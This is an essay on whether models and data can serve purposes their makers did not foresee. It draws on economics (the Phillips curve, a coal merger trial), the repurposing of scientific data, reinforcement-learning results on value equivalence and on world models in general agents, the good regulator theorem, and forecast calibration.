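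The cigarette example raises a similar difficulty. Friedman wrote that economists would "doubtless" have recognized in advance that their model would fail under price controls. They could hardly have learned this from its success with taxes. They would have had to know that cigarette firms care about their brands, and so that one of the model's assumptions was false in a way that mattered. The economist Dani Rodrik calls an assumption critical if replacing it with a more realistic one would substantially change the answer. In *The evidential role of economic models in legal proceedings*, Peruzzi (2026) gives the example of predicting the effects of price controls on cigarettes, where the assumption that firms have no power over prices is critical but the exact number of firms is not. A new use can therefore make a harmless assumption critical without anyone changing the model.

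### The Phillips curve

In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. The economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew the curve for the United States in 1960 and called it a "menu of choice". According to the usual history, many economists then believed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Picchio retells this history in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered* but notes that some historians dispute it.

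A simplified economy shows what is wrong with that idea. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expect, with everything in per cent:

unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

When prices rise faster than people expected, wages lag behind, so employers can afford to hire more workers. The workers accept the jobs because they still judge their pay by the old prices. Now suppose that inflation has varied between 0 and 4% for many years and that people have always expected 2%. A statistician who has records of inflation and unemployment, but not of expectations, will find that

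unemployment = 6 − ½ × inflation

This line fits her data perfectly, giving unemployment of 5.5% when inflation is 1% and 4.5% when inflation is 3%. She can fit it to half of her records and predict the other half without error. It also suggests that inflation of 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%.

A government that tries this will succeed at first, because people still expect inflation of 2%. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation stays at 6%. To get unemployment back to 3%, the government would need inflation of 10%, and then 14% once people expected 10%. If it gave up and cut inflation to 2% while people still expected 6%, unemployment would rise to 7% until expectations fell. The statistician's line was adequate for forecasting under the old policy, but not for choosing a new one. More data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, since expectations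 never changed in her records.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this a general criticism of the large statistical models governments used to compare policies. When a policy changes, people change their expectations and behavior, so the relationships economists estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Lucas gives other examples, including how consumption and investment depend on wages, interest rates and taxes. For instance, if people save most of a tax rebate because they know it won't be repeated, a government could badly underestimate how much they would spend after a permanent tax cut.

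Friedman criticized the Phillips curve in his 1968 presidential address to the American Economic Association. Picchio points out that this criticism fits badly with Friedman's 1953 essay. The curve had been predicting well, and Friedman objected that it left out what workers believe. A defender of the curve could have used the essay to reply that workers' beliefs were irrelevant, because nobody had designed the curve to predict them. Friedman turned out to be largely right. His account allowed for inflation and unemployment rising together, as they did in the recession of 1973 to 1975. Picchio takes this as evidence that examining a model's assumptions is useful. It is good evidence, though it comes from one episode in which the price of oil also jumped.

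Friedman could have answered that he was being consistent, because the Phillips curve had passed its tests as a forecasting tool but nobody had yet tested it as a guide to a new policy. That reply is fair, but a government cannot test a policy of high inflation without adopting it. Until then, it has to rely on some idea of why the curve has held so far, such as the one Friedman supplied.

A change of policy does not always upset the old relationships. In October 1979 the US central bank, under Paul Volcker, changed its policy to bring down inflation. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that this directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it directly affected the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. Lucas's argument is a reason to ask whether a relationship will survive a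 new policy, but it does not settle the question.

A model that includes expectations would have served the government in the example better, since it is right under both policies. But it could still fail after another change of policy. If the new policy made inflation high and erratic, unions might insist on automatic pay rises. Unexpected inflation would then have less effect on hiring, and the ½ in the equation would be too large.

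### Data in the hands of strangers

The government could have asked the statistician what she had left out, but someone who downloads a data set from a public archive may have nobody to ask. Bokulich and Parker hold that data are adequate or inadequate only for particular purposes. They distinguish reusing data to answer the same question again from repurposing them to answer a different one.

In 2019 Kevin Lewis and colleagues repurposed navigation data from the Mars rover Curiosity to measure gravity. The rover had no instrument for this, but it carried gyroscopes and accelerometers so that it could navigate steep and rocky ground without tipping over, and an accelerometer that is standing still responds to gravity. Lewis and his colleagues recalibrated the data, corrected them for other influences and worked out how gravity changed as the rover climbed Mount Sharp, a mountain about five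 kilometres high inside a crater. The results showed that the rock underneath was too light and porous to have ever been buried under five kilometres of sediment. This counted against the theory that the crater had once been full and that erosion had left the mountain behind.

Lewis could use the data because scientists understood how the accelerometers responded to gravity and the detailed readings had survived, not because the data had been good enough for driving. If the engineers had kept only a daily note of whether the rover was level, it would have served their own records of safe driving just as well, but Lewis could not have used it.

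What a user can do with data also depends on her other knowledge and tools. Suppose a rain gauge shows 35 millimetres, but wind has carried some of the rain past it and the true figure is about 41. The reading is good enough for a meteorologist who only wants to know whether more than 10 millimetres fell. If she needs the amount to within 5 per cent, the reading is too low, but she can correct it if she has wind records and a formula for the loss. A colleague who knows the true rainfall could use the same reading to estimate the wind. Bokulich and Parker therefore add a kind of adequacy that depends on resources. Data are adequate in this sense if the user's knowledge and tools give her some coherent way to achieve her purpose with the data.

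Repurposing can also go wrong because of errors that did not matter for the original purpose. To find out whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, a geologist can date the impact and the extinction by the same method and see whether the dates agree. Bokulich and Parker note that this works even if the method is off by several million years, as long as it is off by the same amount for both. Suppose that both events happened 66 million years ago and the method dates both to 68 million. The geologist correctly concludes that they coincided. Someone else then compares her date for the extinction with the date of a volcanic eruption, which another method has correctly put at 67 million years ago. He will wrongly conclude that the dinosaurs died out a million years before the eruption instead of a million years after it.

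Bokulich and Parker recommend that data come with a record of why the data were collected and how they were later changed. The original purpose is a clue to which errors the collectors took care to avoid and which they may have ignored. Others could borrow from the geologist's paper much more safely if she had stated in it that she checked only whether the dates agreed.

### When neither side knows enough

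Wallis's objection, that adequacy for purpose may be a poor test of data when the makers and users are different people, came from microbiome research, where scientists sequence fragments of DNA from a sample of soil or gut contents and use software to work out which microbes they came from. The software needs a rule for how much matching DNA is enough to report a microbe. According to the summary of a data set on these programs, *Metagenomics tools employed in microbiome research, 2018-2023, per peer-reviewed publications* (2024), nobody has established a single correct way to make such choices, and programs may differ in how they make them.

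Suppose one program reports a microbe if at least ten fragments match it, while another requires a thousand. If 200 fragments in a sample match a dangerous bacterium, only the first program reports it. A doctor looking for the cause of an infection may prefer that program, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed infection. An ecologist counting the species in a pond may prefer the stricter one, so that traces of contamination don't inflate her count. The scientist who runs the software for a public database does not know which of them will use the results. The doctor and the ecologist know what they want, but they may see only a list of microbes, without the threshold that produced it.

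In microbiome research, users often lack the information they need to judge adequacy for themselves. This is a problem for a reply one could make on behalf of Bokulich and Parker, that the scientist does not have to judge adequacy as long as she tells users enough to do it. The data set on microbiome software was meant to document how the software's assumptions vary, but scientists report their methods too inconsistently for that. In *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse*, Kelliher, Ettinger and colleagues surveyed more than 700 microbiome researchers and found that many had trouble with the records that accompany other people's data and with processing the data.

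The objection is therefore serious, but it is about whether anyone can judge the data's adequacy, not whether the data are adequate. The strict program's list is inadequate for the doctor even if nobody can tell that it is. Better records would help, but the scientist still could not choose one threshold that suits everybody.

Users can also change what they are trying to do. One proposal in the philosophy of data, developed for research on coral reefs, is to evaluate purposes as well as data. A purpose is better if it serves a further purpose that people care about and they have, or could get, adequate data for it. Suppose a park manager hopes to use fossil reefs to predict which of her corals will die in the next ten years. A layer of fossil reef can mix corals that lived centuries apart, so the data are probably inadequate for that. They may still show which types of coral survived earlier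 warm periods, and this could help her decide which to protect. Researchers can alternate between adjusting the purpose to the data and looking for better data. This helps only users who know the limits of their data.

### A coal merger in court

Some users have a reason to look for a model's faults. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to stop two coal companies, Peabody Energy and Arch Resources, from combining their mines in a region that supplied 40 per cent of the country's coal. Peruzzi uses the case to examine what happens to economic models in court. The commission's expert used a model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838, using two owners of mineral springs as his example. In this model, a few firms sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to produce. The expert calculated that the merger would raise prices and cost customers more than a billion dollars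 over ten years.

The companies' expert replied that the model left out the decline of coal. Power stations were already closing or switching to gas and renewable energy, the expert argued, and higher prices would drive more customers away for good, so the companies had less freedom to raise prices than the model implied. The judge discussed the dispute at length, then wrote that the court "need not decisively sift through various models and theories". The court sided with the commission, relying mainly on a much simpler calculation of how concentrated the market would become.

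That calculation, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. If firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², which is 2ab. Peabody and Arch had a combined share of 68 per cent, and the merger would have raised the index from 2,707 to 4,965. The companies' experts did not dispute the arithmetic. But the index measures how few firms there are, not how hard they compete, and a firm may have a large share because it is better than its rivals.

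Peruzzi's explanation is that the model had two purposes. Its epistemic purpose was to find out what the merger would do to prices, and its legal purpose was to give the court persuasive evidence. A model can be adequate for the first and fail at the second, because building it involves many choices that an opposing expert can question, which Peruzzi calls a large "attack surface". Parker's account already allows that a model can be inadequate because its users cannot follow it. Peruzzi thinks this account is a good start but does not explain why courts keep setting aside models that may be sound.

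The case shows that rejecting a model can leave people relying on something worse. It does not show that the model was sound, since the objection about coal's decline may have been correct and the court never decided. The index also depended on the court's earlier, disputable decision to treat coal from this region as a separate market. If that coal had been a third of a wider fuel market, each company's share would have been a third as large, and the merger would have added about 250 points to the index instead of 2,258.

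Peruzzi's argument also complicates the advice to document everything. A list of the choices behind a model helps a careful user judge whether it suits her purpose, but it also helps an opposing lawyer decide what to attack. An expert who expects to be cross-examined may be tempted to choose a cruder method with less to document.

### What can a maker pass on?

A maker who doesn't know her users can still tell them what she assumed, where she tested the model and how accurate it was there. A label that states only the intended use, as the rules for medical devices often require, is less help to someone with a different use in mind. For example, the statistician with the Phillips curve could truthfully have written that she had no data on expectations, that inflation in her records was never above 4%, and that her line was almost exactly right within this range. A government considering inflation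 of 6% would then have known it was going beyond her evidence.

But stating the tested range is not always enough. Suppose her records had included one year in which an unexpected shock pushed inflation to 6% while people still expected 2%. Unemployment would have been 3%, exactly as the line predicts. She would have extended the tested range on her label to 6%, and the government would have taken the label as reassurance when it needed a warning. She needed to write that the line holds only while people expect inflation of 2%, and she could have done so only if she had known that expectations matter.

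Jacquart (2016), in *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*, draws on astrophysics, where scientists often have to draw large conclusions from few observations. She distinguishes how similar a model is to its target from how adequate it is as a tool for answering questions. Both judgements depend on a purpose. But she argues that whether scientists can extend a model to something new depends on its similarity to the target, and that choices they made while building it can limit where else it will work.

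Accuracy does seem to matter again when a model is put to a new use, because a statement about accuracy helps people with more purposes than a statement about adequacy does. If the maker of a rain gauge says only that it is adequate for flood warnings, she mainly helps people who issue flood warnings. If she adds that it reads about 15 per cent low in a strong wind, a farmer, an insurer or a historian can each work out whether it is good enough for them, since that figure is true whatever they use the gauge for.

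She still has to decide which kinds of accuracy to aim for and report. *Data, Text & Simulation*, a post on the palaeontology blog Extinct, describes Bokulich's view that there is no single kind of fidelity and that nobody can make data ideal for every task. Bokulich and Parker discuss an example, a reconstruction of global temperature over the past 11,300 years that Shaun Marcott and colleagues built from records at 73 sites. Their method smoothed out short warm and cold spells, which matters little for studying the long-term trend. But they also wanted to know how unusual recent temperatures are, and smoothing makes a recent warm spell look more exceptional than it is. On the standard reconstruction, recent temperatures were higher than in about 82 per cent of the period. After the team allowed for the lost variation, the figure was about 72 per cent.

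Bokulich and Parker expect accurate, precise and detailed data to suit a broad range of purposes, and Parker expects much the same of models. Each added purpose can only reduce the number of models that are adequate for all of them, so a maker with many unknown users has less room for convenient errors than a maker with one user. The Phillips curve suggests which errors she should worry about most. The statistician's line matched all her records of inflation and unemployment, and it would have served any number of people who only wanted to forecast one from the other. It failed the first user who tried to change one of them, because it was wrong about what unemployment depends on. A maker who doesn't know whether her users will forecast the economy or try to change it has a reason to find out what unemployment depends on, even if none of the users she knows about needs that information.

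## Must a model that serves every purpose be true?

Each new kind of user can rule out models that were adequate for the others. The statistician's line for the Phillips curve, for example, was inadequate for the government's plans. If a model had to be adequate for every possible user, perhaps only a true one would be left. AI researchers have proved a version of this for simplified worlds, and their proofs show how varied the purposes must be before a model adequate for all of them has to be true.

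### Models that lead to the same plans

The proofs come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The world starts in some state, such as a position on a chessboard. The program, or agent, takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A value function gives each state a number, usually the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows a certain policy. In this field, a model consists of the probability of each next state after each action, and the rewards.

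An agent can plan with a model by repeating one calculation. It takes a policy and a provisional value function, and works out a new value for each state s:

new value of s = expected reward for the next step + γ × expected value of the next state

Here γ is a number below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If the model is right, enough repetitions lead to the true values of the policy, whatever values the agent started from.

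In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) proposed judging models by this calculation alone. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if the calculation gives the same result in both models for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. An agent that will use only those policies and functions has no reason to prefer either model unless one is simpler or easier to learn.

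Suppose half the passengers a taxi driver picks up at the station want to go to the airport and half to a remote village. None want to go to the town centre. He can expect to earn another £10 that evening if he ends up at the airport, nothing if he ends up in the village, and £5 if he ends up in the town centre. Leaving aside the fare, the expected value of a trip is therefore ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = £5. A model that predicts that every passenger will go to the town centre also gives £5. This model is wrong about every trip, but it serves him as well as a true one if he only wants to know whether a trip is worth his while.

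Now a council planner asks how often taxis from the station end up in the town centre. Her value function gives C a value of 1 and the other two places 0. The right answer is 0, and the model gives 1. A model that satisfies both of them has to give the three places probabilities a, b and c such that

10a + 5c = 5

c = 0

a + b + c = 1

The only solution is a = b = ½ and c = 0, which are the true values. In this tiny world, two purposes are enough to rule out every false model.

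### Adding purposes

The same holds in larger worlds. Let a purpose be a policy paired with a value function. Adding a purpose can never enlarge the set of adequate models, because a model must pass the new test as well as all the old ones. The true model passes every test. Grimm and colleagues proved that when the purposes cover all policies and all value functions, the set contains only the true model, or is empty if the true model is outside the class under consideration.

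A finite number of purposes is enough for this, because each one supplies an equation for every state. In a world with ten states and two actions, a model has 200 transition probabilities, and 20 suitably different purposes determine them all. But the purposes have to be different. If a second taxi driver expects to earn exactly twice as much everywhere, his values are 20, 0 and 10, and the model that always predicts the town centre gives him the right answer too. A thousand drivers whose values were multiples of the first driver's would rule out no other models. A long list of satisfied users is therefore weak evidence that a model is true if they all wanted much the same thing, as the statistician's forecasters did.

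The proof also requires exact agreement, whereas most users can tolerate small errors. Suppose that in a model 60 per cent of passengers go to the airport and 40 per cent to the village, and that each figure is off by 10 percentage points. If the two destinations differ in value to a driver by at most £1, the driver's expected value is wrong by at most 10p. If the airport is worth £10,000 more than the village, the same model is wrong by £1,000. A nearly true model is therefore nearly adequate for every purpose with limited stakes, but if the stakes are unlimited, any error can matter.

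### When the truth is out of reach

The other possibility, that no model serves every purpose, is probably more common in practice. Suppose the driver's phone can store only models that name a single destination. "Always the town centre" gives him the right value but gives the planner a wrong answer. "Always the airport" is right for the planner but makes the trip look £5 better than it is, and "always the village" makes it look £5 worse. None of the three is adequate for both users. Somebody has to decide whose question matters more, and the facts about the passengers do not determine the answer.

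Any learner of limited capacity is in this position if the world is complicated enough. It cannot reach the truth, and each further purpose is likely to make it less accurate on the others. This weakens the argument that a maker with unknown users should simply aim at the truth. She may have to settle for an approximation, which will serve some purposes better than others whether or not she intends it to.

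The usual way to choose an approximation is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the observed data most probable. Grimm and colleagues proved that this method, which looks neutral because it ignores how the model will be used, can fail to select a model that would have allowed perfect planning. One of their examples, with the numbers slightly changed, shows how.

A courier earns £1 each time she arrives at the depot. From there she can take either of two routes. Each route may bring her straight back to the depot or leave her in the northern or southern suburb, from which her next trip always takes her back. The learner's models have one adjustable number for each route, the probability that it leaves her in the north. They split the remaining probability equally between the depot and the south.

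| | Depot | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, truth | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Route 1, best fit to the data | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Route 1, value equivalent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Route 2, truth and both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The courier should take route 1, which is more likely to bring her straight back. Over a thousand trips she would earn about £667, compared with £625 on route 2. The best fit gets the north exactly right, but in doing so it underestimates her chance of returning to the depot, and she would choose route 2 if she relied on it. With the value-equivalent model she would choose route 1, and its figure for her expected earnings is exactly right. Yet it is absurd as a description, because it gives route 1 no chance of leading north. A statistician would reject it the first time the courier took route 1 and ended up there.

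In the original example, no model in the learner's class gives exactly the right earnings, but the one that comes closest still leads the learner to the better action, while the best fit leads it to the worse one. Grimm and colleagues also compared the two methods on three simple control tasks, deliberately restricting what the models could represent: catching a falling ball, finding a corner in a building with four rooms, and balancing a pole on a cart. Agents that planned with value-equivalent models generally did better, especially where the restrictions were tight. The tasks were small, and the researchers tested each agent on the task its model was built for. The results therefore support fitting a model to a known purpose, but do not show how well such a model works when the purpose changes.

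### Every policy, but only one reward

The courier's odd model gives not only her best route but also the correct value for every policy she could adopt, as long as her pay stays the same. From either suburb she always returns to the depot next, so the two suburbs are worth the same to her under any policy, and confusing them doesn't change the values.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, asked which models would qualify if a model only had to give each policy its correct value under one fixed reward. In general, many false models qualify. If the state includes something that never affects the values, such as the background of an image, a model can have it behave in any way. Every model that is right about the value of every policy still leads to an optimal plan. This is consistent with the earlier result that only the true model is correct for all policies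 and all value functions, because that result included arbitrary value functions, such as one that values the north and not the south. No policy produces that function under the courier's present pay.

In the building with four rooms, the agent can move only up, down, left or right, but one of the surviving models also contains many diagonal moves. Its errors balance so exactly that every policy has the same value in the model as in the building.

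Testing a model on many policies therefore can't replace testing it on a variety of rewards. If someone starts paying the courier only for visits to the north, she will use her model and choose route 2, because in the model route 1 never leads there. In fact route 1 is twice as likely as route 2 to take her north. Eliminating all the false models would require a range of rewards like this one, each for visits to a single place. Each reward tests how often she would reach that place according to the model, and a model that gives every policy the right value under every such reward must have all the transition probabilities right.

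Working systems face even fewer demands than this. MuZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari video games, trains its model in a way that roughly amounts to getting the values right for its current policy, according to Grimm and colleagues. They changed the training so that the model also had to suit policies the program had followed earlier, and its median score over 57 Atari games improved. The reward in each game was still the score, so a model trained this way might contain little information about on-screen objects that never affect the score, and nobody would find out until someone gave the program a different task.

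### What a competent agent has to know

No real system will ever have to serve every conceivable purpose exactly, so Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it is fairly good at a wide range of tasks. They proved that a certain kind of general agent must have an inner representation of the world. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no inner representation of it.

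They consider worlds with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

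If an agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, where n is at least 2, then anyone who knows what it would do for each goal can work out how the world behaves. For a transition with a true probability P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose that pushing a door opens it with probability 0.3. The agent has to push it 20 times and can aim for either at most r successes or more than r. Its first move commits it to one of these goals. The chance of at most five successes is 42 per cent, and the chance of at most six is 61 per cent. As r increases, the best agent will therefore switch from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches six. An observer who sees it switch there can estimate the probability as 6/20, or 0.3. A less reliable agent makes the estimate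 less certain. With a δ of 0.3, it might switch at five, since 42 per cent is not too far below the other goal's 58 per cent, and the observer would then estimate 0.25.

The result is impressive because it assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training. Even a poor agent must encode a good model if it can handle long enough goals, because a large n makes up for a large δ. The proof needs only a set of n rather simple goals, not every goal of depth n. But these goals are unusual, since they involve repeating one action many times and hitting a target number of successes. An AI system could be good at everything people normally ask of it without being competent at these goals.

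Richens and colleagues tested how much this matters in a random world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of experience, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one small artificial world, and a small average error can hide a large relative error in the probability of a rare transition.

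### Rare events

The formula allows large relative errors about rare events. With a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, (n − 1)(1 − δ) is 45. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, so the estimate lies between about 0.39 and 0.61, which is good enough for many purposes. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error is at most √(0.001998/45), or about 0.0067, which is nearly seven times the probability itself. The estimate could be anything from zero to 0.0077.

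To guarantee an error of no more than a tenth of the true probability, the observer would need an agent that can handle goals of depth 224 in the first case and about 222,000 in the second. Goals this deep are needed because, if an agent pushes the door 50 times, the most likely result is that it never opens, whether the true probability of its opening is zero, 0.001 or 0.01. The best agent would make exactly the same choices for all three probabilities, so the observer cannot tell from those choices which probability is true.

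The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a particular agent may know a lot about rare events, but competence at these goals doesn't require it to. Suppose the rare event is a fire that would cost £10 million. At the true probability of 0.001, the expected loss is £10,000 each time the agent takes the action. An estimate of 0.0077 would put the loss at £77,000, and an estimate of zero would put it at nothing. Both estimates would be useless to an insurer. But the goals in the theorem are all-or-nothing, so burning down the building counts no more heavily than running out of time. Value equivalence is stricter here because a value function can weight the fire by how much damage it does.

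### Agents that need no model

Success over a wide range of purposes does not require a true model, however, if all the purposes are immediate. Richens and colleagues also considered agents whose goals all concern the very next state, and proved that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, put no limits on the transition probabilities. If the goal is to open a door at once, the agent only has to know which of two buttons is likelier to open it. It will press the same button whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent. Such a ranking contains much less information than a model.

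An agent also needs to know less to pursue new goals than to cope with new surroundings. Suppose a boiler room has a warning light that changes with the boiler's temperature. An agent can achieve any goal in that room by knowing how the temperature and the light are likely to change together. It doesn't have to know whether the light depends on the boiler or the boiler on the light, unless someone fits a faulty light. Richens and Tom Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned what causes what. The government that raised inflation faced new surroundings, because its policy changed how the economy worked.

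Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information needed to simulate the world, not that the agent plans by simulating anything. Richens and colleagues say so, and add that their proof covers only agents that can see the whole state of the world.

### Agents that gamble or cannot see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the restrictions. The original proof assumed the agent always does the same thing in the same situation. An agent that sometimes chooses at random can avoid finding out exactly which option is better, so an observer learns less from it. Cifuentes showed that an observer can still approximately recover the transition probabilities from its behaviour, as long as its failure rate is below a half. At a half, the agent could choose between any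 two goals by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing about those probabilities.

The guarantee is weaker than before. With a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is now at most about 0.19 instead of 0.105. For a probability of 0.001, it is at most about 0.07, or seventy times the true probability. But Cifuentes improved the result for agents that do not randomize. They need to be competent only at goals that offer a choice between two sequences, and for long goals the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

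The extension to agents that see only part of the world, or even nothing, is harder to believe. An agent in a pitch-dark building presumably cannot learn its way around, yet the theorem implies that its behaviour encodes the building's transition probabilities. The theorem applies even here because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually visit every room as often as it needs to, so it can do as well as possible without knowing where it is. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, between "at most r successes" and "more than r", which it cannot make well without knowing the probability of success. Cifuentes points out that the agent could achieve a goal without ever noticing, and that the result might be false if slowness were penalised. Real tasks nearly always have deadlines, so this part of the extension is mainly of theoretical interest.

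### The good regulator theorem

The idea that success requires a model is much older than reinforcement learning. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who studied control in machines and living things, published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They concluded that anyone who designs a successful regulator has to make a model. Many people have cited the title, but the proof supports a much weaker claim.

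Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that sees the state of a system and responds to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that if it also contains no unnecessary randomness, it always responds to the same state in the same way, which is what they meant by a model. A regulator that gives the same response to every state also meets this definition. Suppose a cellar stays at exactly 5 °C with the heating off. A controller that always leaves the heating off makes the temperature perfectly predictable, so it counts as a good regulator and a model of the cellar, even though it contains no information about the cellar and keeps it uncomfortably cold.

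John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics, and offered two repairs. In the milder one, the regulator sees only some evidence about the system and tries to get the best result on average. If it is optimal and has no unnecessary parts, it behaves as though it worked out the probabilities of the system's possible states from the evidence and acted only on those. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves the same for regulators that aim at predictability, and stresses that such results describe only behaviour, which leaves open whether anything inside the regulator represents the system.

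Wentworth's other repair does concern the inside of the regulator, and it depends mainly on uncertainty about purposes. The regulator receives some evidence, stores some information from it, and only then learns which task it has to perform. Similarly, a clerk might inspect crates of fruit and leave a note on each for the manager, who learns the price later and decides whether to buy. A crate is worth £100 if the fruit is sound and nothing if it has spoiled. One crate has a 30 per cent chance of being spoiled, so it is worth £70 on average. Another has a 40 per cent chance and is worth £60. If the price is always £50, the clerk can write "buy" on both notes. If the price might be anything, it will sometimes be £65, and the manager should then buy the first crate and refuse the second, so the notes have to differ. The same is true of any two crates with different chances of being spoiled,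 so each note must contain enough to work out the exact probability.

In general, suppose the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities changes the best action in at least one of them. The regulator's memory must then determine the probabilities of all the system's states. If the memory also stores nothing unnecessary, it contains exactly those probabilities. If it could store unnecessary information, the clerk could staple all his measurements to the note. The manager could then calculate the probability, but the note would be more a collection of data than a model.

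This result comes closer to the question of unknown purposes than the original theorem did, but it requires perfect performance, while the theorem by Richens and colleagues allows for failures. The two results also concern different knowledge. The clerk must track the present state of the crate, but he need not know how fast fruit spoils unless a later task depends on it. The agents in the theorem by Richens and colleagues can see the present state, but they must know how it will change.

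Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about what it regulates, and as revising them consistently when its sensor readings change. A device meant to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C, for example, is a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it will keep the room in that range for ever. If the device is a thermostat that is only ever on when the room is between 19 and 22 °C, the observer can treat "on" as the belief that the temperature is between those two values.

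Virgo and colleagues say that the observer contributes the interpretation, and that it may be trivial. Their theorem lets us interpret a doorstop as believing that the door is in a position where it will stay open. The doorstop has only one internal state, so this belief never changes, and we learn nothing by attributing it. A detective who eliminates suspects one at a time has beliefs that depend on the evidence, and describing those beliefs explains what the detective does. The theorem can cover every regulator because it requires so little of a model. It is a useful warning against concluding that a machine understands its surroundings just because it copes with them. The proofs by Wentworth and by Richens and colleagues yield more substantial models because they require success at a variety of tasks, or at long ones.

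### What is not on the list

In all these results, "every purpose" means every purpose that someone can state in terms of the listed states. In the taxi driver's world, the list contained the airport, the village and the town centre. A model that served every purpose would be true about how often passengers go to each place, but it could be false about why. Half the passengers might be pilots, or they might all toss coins to choose. Both explanations give the same probabilities, so models based on either would do equally well under any value function over the three places. If the list covered everything people can observe, a model that served every purpose would be much like van Fraassen's empirically adequate theory, which can be false about everything else. In an extreme case that Cifuentes describes, all states look the same to an agent whose goals concern only what it observes, and the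 agent can be optimal while knowing nothing about how the states change.

This hardly matters to a taxi driver as long as the probabilities stay the same, because the passengers' reasons then make no difference to his earnings. But a strike will empty his taxi if the passengers are pilots, though not if they are tossing coins. Grimm and Richens and their colleagues assume that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and that its probabilities never change. The statistician's list left out expectations. As long as expectations stayed the same, she could have added any number of purposes concerning inflation and unemployment without finding a fault in her line.

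## Can one set of forecasts serve users whose aims are unknown?

A forecaster gives her users only one number a day, the chance of rain. Two people she has never met use it, one to decide whether to pour concrete and the other to decide whether to put up an awning. This is about the simplest case of a model with unforeseen uses, and mathematicians have worked out in some detail what she can promise such users.

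### Scores, calibration and regret

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on her forecast and on what happens. With the Brier score, the best-known rule, the penalty is (x − p)², where p is the forecast probability of rain and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30 per cent gets a penalty of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. A scoring rule is proper if she can never expect a lower penalty from stating a probability she doesn't believe. The Brier score is proper. If she believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for saying zero. If the penalty were the distance between x and p, she would expect 0.42 for saying 30 per cent and 0.30 for saying zero, so she would do better to pretend she was sure it would stay dry.

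A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* made this definition standard. Suppose that over ten days she gives a 70 per cent chance six times and a 20 per cent chance four times. Perfect calibration would mean 4.2 wet days in the first group and 0.8 in the second. If it rains on three days in the first group and two in the second, she is off by 1.2 days in each, and her total calibration error is 2.4 days.

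Regret measures how much more a particular user loses by trusting the forecasts than she would have lost with a constant forecast of the true frequency. Suppose a stallholder can put up an awning for £60 or risk £100 of damage if it rains. If she trusts those ten forecasts, she puts up the awning on six days and it rains on two of the others, which costs her £560 in total. With a constant forecast of 50 per cent, the true frequency over the ten days, she would never have put it up and would have lost £500. Her regret is therefore £60. Forecasts have low regret if the regret per day shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

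### A better score and a worse decision

A forecast error that barely changes the score can matter much more to a user. Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in each period, and the forecast is always 1 per cent. The error raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0001 per period, from 0.0196 to 0.0197. A user who can avert a loss of 1 by paying 0.015 each period should do so, because her expected loss is otherwise 0.02. If she trusts the forecast, she expects to lose only 0.01, so she does nothing and loses an extra 0.005 per period on average, fifty times the increase in the penalty.

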